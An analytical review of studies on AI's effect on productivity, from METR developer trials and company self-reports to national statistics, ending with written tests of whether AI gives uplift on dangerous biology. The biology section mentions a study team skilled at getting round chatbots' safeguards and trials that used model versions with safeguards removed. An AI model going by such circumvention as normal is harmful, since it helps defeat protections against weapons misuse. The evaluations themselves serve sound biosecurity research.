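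Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, which the researchers adjusted because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%. Economists and machine-learning experts were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%. Although the developers misjudged AI's effect, they were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

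People could easily overestimate AI's benefit, since they don't do the same task twice to compare. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter. But the freelancers in the Copilot trial guessed that it raised their productivity by 35%, well below the measured gain. Surveys that ask people how much faster AI makes them could therefore overstate or understate the gain.

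The trial also shows that the measured effect of AI depends heavily on what researchers count. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed. Since they also took 19% longer, they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour worked. A study that counted lines would have reported a sizable gain from the same work. Some of the extra code, such as additional tests, may have been useful, but the developers had not thought it necessary when they described the task.

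Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their projects so well that they learned little from it. The projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The evidence was unclear on ten other reasons and counted against the remaining six, which included cheating and the use of outdated models. With only 16 developers, the trial could not test so many explanations properly.

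For a reader who expected AI to save 20% of the time, with a prior SD of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, the shrinkage formula reduces the 19% slowdown to about 13%. The result is therefore hard to dismiss as noise, but it describes experts working on familiar code with early-2025 tools. Becker and colleagues say that AI could greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might help even these developers.

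### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can edit files and run programs with little supervision. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report the results from more than 800 tasks.

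| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later results are null. But the returning developers' result differs from the original by about 2.3 standard errors on the logarithmic scale, which would be unusual by chance alone. Better tools may explain much of the change, though six of the original developers did not return, and those who did may have chosen different tasks.

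METR thinks the new figures understate the gain, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the people who gain most from it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

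An invented example shows how much this can hide. A developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI.

| Tasks | Minutes each without AI | Minutes each with AI | Submitted to the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four in code she knows well | 60 | 66 | Yes |
| Three routine changes | 60 | 52 | Yes |
| Three that AI can nearly finish alone | 60 | 20 | No |

AI cuts the developer's total time on all ten tasks from 600 minutes to 480, a saving of 20%. The trial finds no effect because she submits only seven of them, which would take 420 minutes with or without AI. Random assignment works perfectly on those seven tasks, and recruiting a thousand developers who behave like her would only make the estimate of zero more precise.

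A colleague with ten similar tasks might work twice as fast with AI but refuse to join the trial. Together the two developers would save 35% of their time, yet the trial would still show no speedup.

METR probably made this selection worse by cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50, which no longer compensated some developers for the time they would lose. Some participants were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks when they can't use AI, the tasks they do finish make working without AI look faster than it is.

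Agents also make time harder to measure. Suppose an agent works on a task for 40 minutes, and the developer spends ten of those minutes on instructions and checks and the rest on something else. The task took ten minutes of her time, but if she records 40, most of the benefit doesn't show up in the data. Developers told METR that they found it difficult to report their time in such cases.

Some problems make AI look better than it is. For example, some developers said they now chose different kinds of task because AI was good at them. Suppose a job would take a developer 20 hours by hand but is worth only five hours of effort to her, so she would never do it without AI. If she finishes it in two hours with AI, she gains the equivalent of three hours, but comparing times would show a saving of 18.

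A blogger known as TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used the public data to guess at the size of the selection problem. Across all developers, AI cut the time by about 6%, with a 12% cut on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour and a 5% cut on the others. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the ones with the largest savings, which gave a saving of about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect and does not offer the figure as a best guess. But even 20% could be too low if AI sped up the missing tasks more than any in the data.

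METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup has grown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim in a summary, which says the data suggest "material acceleration" from newer models. The numbers alone do not establish that. The case for a larger gain also depends on what developers said about their refusals, and they may overestimate AI, as the first group did. Still, turning down paid work to avoid giving up a tool is stronger evidence than praising it in a survey.

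METR is considering several new designs, but each brings back an earlier problem. Giving everyone the same task would stop developers from withholding the tasks that AI helps most, but the task might not resemble their work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also reduce how often they withhold tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. Short trials with higher pay may be the best compromise, if people will give up AI for a few days but not for months.

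### Results from 2026

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Microsoft researchers Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) avoided the problem of refusals by not asking anyone to give up AI. They studied the company's engineers between January and April 2026, as engineers there began using the agents Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. They used engineers who never tried either agent to predict how many pull requests the early adopters would have completed without one. The adopters completed 24% more than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

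Engineers in both groups already had older versions of Copilot, so this is the gain from adding agents to existing AI tools. It is close to the 26% gain that Cui and colleagues found when they compared the old Copilot with no Copilot, but the two figures have different baselines, so they might partly add up.

The study's main weakness is that engineers chose whether to adopt the agents. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found a change of only −1.1%, so the adopters were probably not already pulling ahead. That check could not detect a burst of work that began in January and led people to try the agents. The same doubt applies to the finding that engineers completed 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use one. People who spend all week coding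 tend to use coding tools more and finish more code.

The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but the intervals overlap widely, so there is no clear sign that it faded. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite an earlier study of the Cursor editor in open-source projects, where the gain disappeared by the third month. Microsoft employs all three researchers, sells AI tools and owns the maker of one of the agents.

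Randomised trials from 2026 have mostly returned to set tasks. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide, Galiani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. Everyone did better with AI, and people with less education gained most, much as the new customer-support agents had. But education still affected how well people did in a later exercise without AI, so the assistant had not removed the underlying gap in skill.

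Other differences between people may matter more than education. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) compared people who taught themselves a technical subject with AI to people who used traditional resources. AI raised performance on average, but neither earlier grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained. The people who gained most were good at getting useful answers from the AI and checking them, while those who were bad at this gained little or did worse. The researchers did not assign this ability at random, so the difference in gains may partly reflect something else, such as patience.

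The table shows the main results in one unit, the change in work done in the same time. For studies that measured time, this comes from the reciprocal of the time taken.

| Study | AI tools | What counted as output | Change in work done in the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | One set program that passed 12 tests | +126% |
| Noy and Zhang | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, early 2023 | A short piece of writing | +67% |
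| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Assistant based on GPT-3 | Customer problems resolved | +15% |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, 2022–23 | Pull requests | +26% |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | Developers' own tasks | −16% |
| METR, second trial | Tools from August 2025 on, including agents | Developers' own tasks | +22% for returning developers, +4% for new ones |
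| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Claude Code and Copilot CLI, early 2026 | Completed pull requests | +24% |

The two set tasks show by far the largest gains, although they used some of the oldest tools. Results from the studies of real work range from a loss of 16% to a gain of 26%, but they don't show how much the tools have improved, because the workers, units and comparisons also changed. The newest tools in the table date from early 2026, and models have improved considerably since then.

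Researchers have a great deal of freedom even in choosing what to measure. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used five. With so many to choose from, a team that wants to find an improvement has a good chance of finding one.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more of the code needed revision.

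Suppose a team writes 20 pull requests a week and its reviewers can handle 22. If AI helps the team write 26% more, or about 25, the reviewers can still handle only 22, so the team's output rises by 10%. The backlog grows by about three pull requests a week unless the team finds more reviewers or writes code that needs less checking. Timing the developers who write the code would not measure this, because the extra work falls on their colleagues.

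## Surveys, company figures and national statistics on productivity

Trials of AI at work are expensive, and fewer and fewer people will give up AI to take part in one. Much of the recent evidence comes instead from surveys of workers, figures that AI companies publish about themselves, and payroll and national records. These sources cover many more people and much newer tools than the trials do, but few have a comparison group.

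### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. To measure speed, METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. It also asked three questions about value, meaning whatever the respondents, their teams or their managers would find valuable. In one, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

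The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The median gain in value was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. When METR asked about different dates, the median was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

In the third value question, METR asked people what fraction of their work's value they would have produced without AI. METR intended an answer of one half to mean the same as an answer of two months to the first question, but the two questions gave noticeably different results. Because the answers changed with the wording, they are only a rough guide to the size of the gain.

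The sample is also unusual. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed replied. People who like AI, or have thought a lot about it, were probably more likely to answer.

METR has several reasons to suspect the answers are too high. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged AI's effect in METR's first trial. METR also looked closely at the seven people who gave answers of 10 times or more to at least two questions about value. It could see public work by two of them and is confident both were exaggerating.

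Developers in that first trial overstated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If the people in the survey overstated value by the same factor, a reported doubling would be a real gain of about a third. Nobody knows whether the same factor applies to newer tools and different people.

METR nevertheless calls surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. They are cheap, they can cover many kinds of work, and AI companies can easily run them on their own staff. Trials may become more expensive as tasks done without AI take increasingly longer than those done with it. METR recommends surveying managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more accurately than the people doing the work.

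### Three times as fast, but not three times as valuable

An invented example shows how speed and value can differ. Before AI, a researcher spent 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours choosing experiments and interpreting the results. AI now lets her write the same code in 5 hours, and she spends the 15 hours saved building dashboards and tidying old files.

| Work done in a week with AI | Hours it takes with AI | Hours it would take without AI | Value (points) |
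|---|---|---|---|
| Code for her experiments | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Choosing and interpreting experiments | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Dashboards and tidying | 15 | 80 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 120 | 130 |

She does 120 hours' worth of work in 40 hours, so she can truthfully say that AI makes her three times as fast. But without AI she would have spent the week on the first two rows and produced 100 points of value, so the value of her work has risen by only 30%. She would not have done the dashboards and tidying by hand, because they weren't worth 80 hours of her time.

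She could use the saved time to run more experiments instead. Each batch that used to take 40 hours now takes 25, so she could do 1.6 times as many. Even if AI wrote all her code instantly, each batch would still need 20 hours of her own thinking, so she could at most double her output. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has reached this limit because people there now struggle to review code as fast as AI writes it.

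Comparing task times can also understate the value AI adds, because it may miss valuable work that someone couldn't have done at all without AI.

### What AI companies publish about themselves

AI companies have published several striking figures about their own staff and users. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures from November 2026 and one of Anthropic's. The other figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Claude is Anthropic's AI model.

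| Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March | The AI's own success rate |
| Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | The share of work that AI does |
| Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code a day in mid-2026 as in 2024 | The amount of code |
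| Anthropic's research staff said they produced about 4 times as much with AI | Staff members' guess at their own uplift |
| AI cut the time for tasks in 100,000 conversations by 80% | Claude's guess at the time saved |

None of these figures measures uplift directly, because nobody did comparable work without AI. Only the staff poll even asks about uplift.

We can infer little about time saved from an AI agent's success rate unless we also know how long people spend instructing the agent and checking its work. Suppose researchers give agents 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, or 300 hours in all. The agents finish 46, and the researchers do the other 54 themselves, which takes 162 hours. If instructions and checks take half an hour per task, the total is 212 hours, a saving of 29%. If they take an hour and a half per task, the total is 312 hours, which is 12 hours more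 than the researchers would have spent without the agents.

Between March and October, OpenAI's researchers also changed the kinds of task they gave to agents, so some of the rise from 23% to 46% may come from people learning what agents are good at. The success rate on tasks of four to eight hours also rose, from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If most of those tasks failed, the published success rates were too high. People had also stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

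OpenAI also asked 101 people how many of their colleagues they would give up for three months' access to the best agents. According to The Rundown AI, the median answer was 40% of the team. If the remaining 60% could do the whole team's work, agents would multiply each person's output by about 1.7. That is within the range of METR's answers on value, but it is still based on guesses about a hypothetical trade.

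In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff and asked only about projects they would have worked on anyway. This sensibly excludes extra work, such as dashboards, that they would not otherwise have done. People can still misjudge their own speed, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower than the median answer of 4 times. The poll was larger than some of the company's earlier surveys, which had fewer than 20 respondents. METR (2026) concluded that the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

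Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Another of its examples shows why work that takes little effort with AI is hard to value. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced a type of software error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic lists this among the work that wouldn't have happened without AI, so the company gained the value of the fixes rather than four years of saved time.

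The 26% figure has a similar problem, since Claude's share of the work can grow if people give it extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The index behind the figure weights tasks by how long people would need to do them, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the index as a way for the public to track how far AI is building its own successors, which differs from measuring how much more each employee gets done.

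In another internal test, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a human researcher had gone off course and had Claude suggest a next step. A second copy of Claude judged the suggestion better than the researcher's own step in 64% of cases. The company says this isn't a like-for-like comparison. The test is more useful for comparing models, and the best model's score had risen from 51% five months earlier.

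### From conversations to the whole economy

The last figure in the table, the 80% time saving, is an AI's guess about how much time other people saved. Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long the user spent on it with AI. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about an hour and a half without AI. An 80% saving would make people five times as fast, a much larger gain than most trials have found.

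Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their actual hours. The rank correlation with the actual times was 0.44 for Claude's estimates and 0.50 for the developers' own. Claude's result is impressive given that it saw only a title and a short description of each task. But the test covered only Claude's estimates of how long tasks take people, not its estimates of how long users spent with AI.

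Claude also has no information about what happens after a conversation ends. Suppose a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude, a saving of 80%. If the user then spends half an hour checking and correcting the result, the saving falls to 47%. The saving also depends on the baseline, since a user who isn't a professional might have needed far longer than 90 minutes without Claude, or might never have tried.

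METR (2026) used the same kind of ratio, estimated time without AI divided by estimated time with it, to study logs from coding agents. Even the human's time is hard to measure in these logs, because agents can start other agents and send them messages that look as if a person typed them. A check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no obvious cases where an agent's message had been counted as a person's.

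Anthropic then used Claude's estimates to work out how much AI might raise labour productivity across the US economy. It multiplied the gain on each task by that task's share of US wages and added up the results, counting any task that didn't appear in the conversations as zero. If the whole economy adopted current AI over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year, or about 20% in total. This would double the growth rate since 2019.

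The calculation adds up the logarithms of the gains, which makes a large difference to the result. As a rough example, suppose that 11% of all paid work becomes five times as fast. With logarithms, total output rises by about 19%, because the method assumes that people keep spending as much time on those tasks and that the extra output is useful. But if firms need only the same amount of that work as before, AI frees 80% of the 11%, or 8.8% of all working hours. Filling those hours with the usual mix of work raises total output by just under 10%. Spread over ten years, the first gain is close to Anthropic's 1.8% a year, and the second is about 0.9% a year.

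Anthropic says its figure is not a prediction. Better models could raise it a lot, and slow or uneven adoption could reduce it.

### Payroll records and firms' own accounts

Official records avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on anyone's guess about time. In 2025 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to be useful, such as journalism, teaching and software development. The researchers compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't, before and after the tools arrived.

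"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" found that by 2024 chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations it studied. Its confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 1%, which makes it much stronger evidence than a null result from a small trial. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time.

However, the study measures pay and hours, not output. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of productivity gains reached workers' pay. At 5%, a 3% gain in output would raise pay by 0.15%, and a 20% gain would raise it by only 1%. So the absence of a pay rise is weak evidence that people were getting no more done. The records also end before coding agents became common.

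Managers reported little change too. *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper from February 2026, describes surveys of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These are also opinions, and a senior executive may not notice that a junior analyst now finishes spreadsheets faster.

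### How large gains on tasks become small ones in the economy

Large gains on particular tasks are compatible with small changes in national figures. Suppose AI can help with 30% of the working hours in a country, people use it for a third of those hours, and it cuts the time by 40%. The saving is 0.30 × 0.33 × 0.40, or about 4% of all hours. If half of the saved time goes into producing more, output rises by about 2%, or half a percentage point a year over four years.

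A change of that size is hard to detect. US labour productivity has grown by 2.1% a year on average since 1947, but the rate varies from year to year by much more than half a percentage point. Researchers also can't observe how productivity would have grown without AI. If growth speeds up, the cause may be AI, but it may also be investment, a change in the mix of industries or a recovery from a bad year.

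Workers can save time without producing more. A worker who saves ten minutes on an email may polish the next one or go home earlier. In software teams, extra code may wait in a queue for a reviewer. And if customers don't want more of what a firm sells, its staff may have less to do until it cuts jobs or finds a new product.

Some of the gains may also come later, when firms reorganise their work around AI. Anthropic points out that electricity, computers and the internet transformed productivity mostly by changing how firms organised production, not by speeding up old tasks. An insurer that gives its claims staff a chatbot may save a few minutes per claim, while one that redesigns the process might need far fewer steps. Trials of a few weeks can't capture such changes, and national statistics from the first years of a technology may miss them too. The small effects so far are therefore a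 poor forecast of the effects in ten years, although they are good evidence against claims that AI has already transformed the economy.

### Results whose data nobody else has seen

In November 2024 a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released a paper that seemed to fill the gap between evidence on tasks and evidence on real output. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described a large American company that gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing new materials, with teams receiving it in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the company reportedly made 17% more product prototypes. Newspapers covered the results widely, and two prominent MIT economists praised them.

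In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the research itself. It asked for the paper to be removed from public circulation. It did not explain what it had found, citing student privacy.

The paper would have passed most of the checks that readers usually apply to a trial. It described random assignment, a large sample, nearly two years of results and outcomes that matter to a business. Shrinkage would barely have reduced its estimates, because they looked precise. But these checks are only useful if the data are real, and outsiders couldn't confirm that because the paper didn't name the company and other researchers didn't have the data.

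Its collapse leaves much weaker evidence about AI's effect on discovery. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report in *Science at the Frontier* that 98% of the scientists who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The study drew on scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics, and all three researchers are OpenAI employees or contractors. It is good evidence of how such scientists use AI and what they hope for, but it doesn't measure how much more they discover.

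Company figures pose a milder version of the same problem. There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic invented theirs, but outsiders can rarely check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an exception, because Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration.

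The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The estimate covers only progress on clearly defined tasks. It measures how fast the models improve, which also depends on computing power and the number of staff, so it doesn't measure how much AI helps the people who build them.

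Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on the removed evidence. That makes the 1.9 more credible than a figure from the company alone, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

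## Written tests of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology

Researchers cannot run a trial of real biological attacks, so they use written tasks to test whether AI would help an attacker. Participants answer difficult biology questions or write a plan, and researchers score the results using expert graders or an answer key. Even a perfect plan is only part of what an attacker needs, because someone still has to do the laboratory work.

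### Why the comparison group gets the internet

A chatbot's correct answer to a dangerous question adds little if the person could have found it just as quickly with a search engine. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) therefore compared people who had GPT-4 and the internet with people who had only the internet. Dangerous information turned out to be easier to find online than the researchers had expected.

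The fact that information is already online is a poor reason to dismiss what a chatbot adds, because a beginner still has to find the information, understand it and recognise which sources are right. On one virology test used by Zhang and colleagues, novices with internet access had up to an hour and a half for each question and still got only about 5% right.

The choice of baseline also matters because the internet now includes AI. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. This is a sensible way to track how much AI as a whole has changed what people can do, but it doesn't show what the newest model adds for someone who already has last year's free chatbot.

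### The first planning studies

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked 12 teams of three to plan an attack in an invented scenario. All the teams had the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Each person could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. Eight experts in biology or security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Two of the experts were from RAND, which ran the study.

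Plans from the teams with AI averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and Mouton and colleagues concluded that those models could not help people plan such an attack.

The 12 published scores give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.25 to 0.80 points. The upper end is 0.9 SD, more than four times what Kraft would call a large effect for a school programme, so the trial could not rule out substantial help. It did make it unlikely that AI would raise the average plan to a satisfactory level, because even a gain of 0.80 points would bring the average only to 4.3, and the experts reserved scores of 7 and above for satisfactory plans.

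The make-up of the teams seemed to matter more than the AI. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25 despite having AI. Another extra team, skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, had the highest score, 5.24. Judging by the chat logs, this seemed to come from careful reading of academic papers rather than from the AI. With so few teams, differences in their members' skills could easily hide a real effect of AI or make it look as if there were one.

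OpenAI's trial was larger, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, got GPT-4. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the five tasks, which typically took participants about three hours in total. Experts from the firm marked the answers without knowing who had used AI. GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. The biologists may have gained more partly because they had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions.

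OpenAI reported that none of the gains was statistically significant, but this depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. Among 50 comparisons, a few will probably look significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction therefore divides the usual significance level of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Two groups, five tasks and five measures make 50 comparisons, so each gain would need a p-value below 0.001 to count as significant.

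Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that the correction was unnecessary because the trial had one obvious question, whether AI made people more accurate. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had tested nothing else. If the biologists' gain only just passed that simpler test, which looked only for gains, its 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 1.9 points, which is compatible with almost no help or a great deal.

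Marcus is right about the correction, but he overstates some of the evidence. On one task, four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it. Marcus describes the biologists with GPT-4 as four times more likely to succeed. The difference is 12 percentage points, with an interval from roughly −6 to 31, and if one more biologist without GPT-4 had reached 8, the ratio would have been 2. Marcus also compares the GPT-4 group's better results on all five tasks to five coin tosses landing the same way. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to include stronger biologists would tend to do better on every one.

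Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that neither study was conclusive. He pointed out that participants in OpenAI's trial who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. Someone who made one early mistake could therefore score about as badly as someone who knew nothing, which would hide some real gains.

The null results also soon went out of date. Later in 2024, OpenAI reported that a new model, o1-preview, was significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack, and raised the model's risk rating from low to medium. The company said the model could not meaningfully help novices, but *OpenAI says o1-preview can't meaningfully help novices make chemical and biological weapons* argues that OpenAI's tests did not clearly establish this. RAND itself later published a more worried assessment, *Contemporary Foundation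 AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) warned that flawed safety assessments could create a false sense of security.

### Novices with AI and eight sets of problems

Zhang and colleagues found much larger gains in a February 2026 study. Participants could use several models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and check one model's answers against another's.

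Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered six sets of questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI, so differences in ability between people largely cancel out. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks of up to 13 hours. Most did a single task, and AI access was assigned at random.

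The odds ratio of 4.16 reflects a rise in overall accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. That is a gain of 12 percentage points, or about an eighth fewer wrong answers. These descriptions are all correct, but a fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer sounds far more alarming than still being wrong five times out of six.

Ratios and differences can also rank tasks in a different order.

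| Task | Average score, internet only | Average score, with AI | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | +22.6 |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | +30.9 |
| A programming task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | +61.1 |
| A long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 |

The ratio between the two groups' scores was largest on the virology questions, but AI's gain in points there was the smallest of the three. Both groups scored zero on a second programming task, so there is no ratio to calculate.

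The difference between success rates with and without AI is more useful than their ratio for estimating danger, because multiplying the difference by the number of people who might try gives the expected number of additional successes. Suppose 100 people attempt something harmful and AI quadruples their chance of success. If the chance rises from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, the expected number of successes rises by 0.03. If it rises from 10% to 40%, the expected number rises by 30.

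The marking probably made the ratios larger. Many of the questions listed between four and ten statements, and participants had to pick out all the true ones to get any credit. Suppose there are five statements and someone judges each correctly 60% of the time. The chance of getting all five right is 0.6⁵, or 8%. If AI raises the 60% to 80%, the chance becomes 0.8⁵, or 33%, so an improvement of a third on each statement becomes a fourfold improvement on the question. This marking may still be fair, because one wrong step can ruin a laboratory procedure too. Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that gave partial credit, and people with AI still did better.

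AI did not help on the long design task. The researchers had given every participant the most important published paper, and they suspect this spared participants a search that AI might have made easier. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. On the virology questions, the novices scored 27.7%, while experts with the internet but no AI scored 22.2%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices could take an hour and a half. The result is still remarkable, but it doesn't show that a novice with AI has an expert's skill.

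The main weakness is that only ten people answered the 206 questions in the six sets, and some of them already had experience of testing language models. Other novices might gain more or less. But most of the questions had fixed answers, which left little room for a marker's opinion. Staff at SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where many of the researchers work, had helped write at least two of the tests, but the people who collected the data could not see the answers to the unpublished tests.

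The study offers weaker evidence about safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting round them. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary, describes this as nearly 90% who "reported no difficulty". But the figure comes from an AI model's reading of participants' notes, and someone who never mentioned safeguards would count as having had no difficulty. Many of the questions may not have triggered any safeguards.

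### Trials by AI companies

Companies publish their own trials in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In 2025 Anthropic reported that biologists with PhDs scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone.

In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by giving biologists 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, already published procedure. None had a background in weapons or biodefence. Twelve used a version of Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. The average score was 0.64 out of 1 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone.

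That is a gain of 27 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.73. By ratio, Opus 4.5 helped more than Mythos Preview, but each trial had its own comparison group, and the one for Mythos Preview had only six people. If those six had averaged 0.30 instead of 0.37, the ratio would have been 2.1, even with the same scores from the people who used AI.

Anthropic also counted critical failures, mistakes that would each be enough to make the whole procedure fail. There were 18 possible ones.

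| Who wrote the protocols | Number of protocols | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Opus 4.6 made more critical mistakes than those with the older Opus 4.5. That may be chance, or because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. Small differences between models in trials of this size are weak evidence that one model helps more than another.

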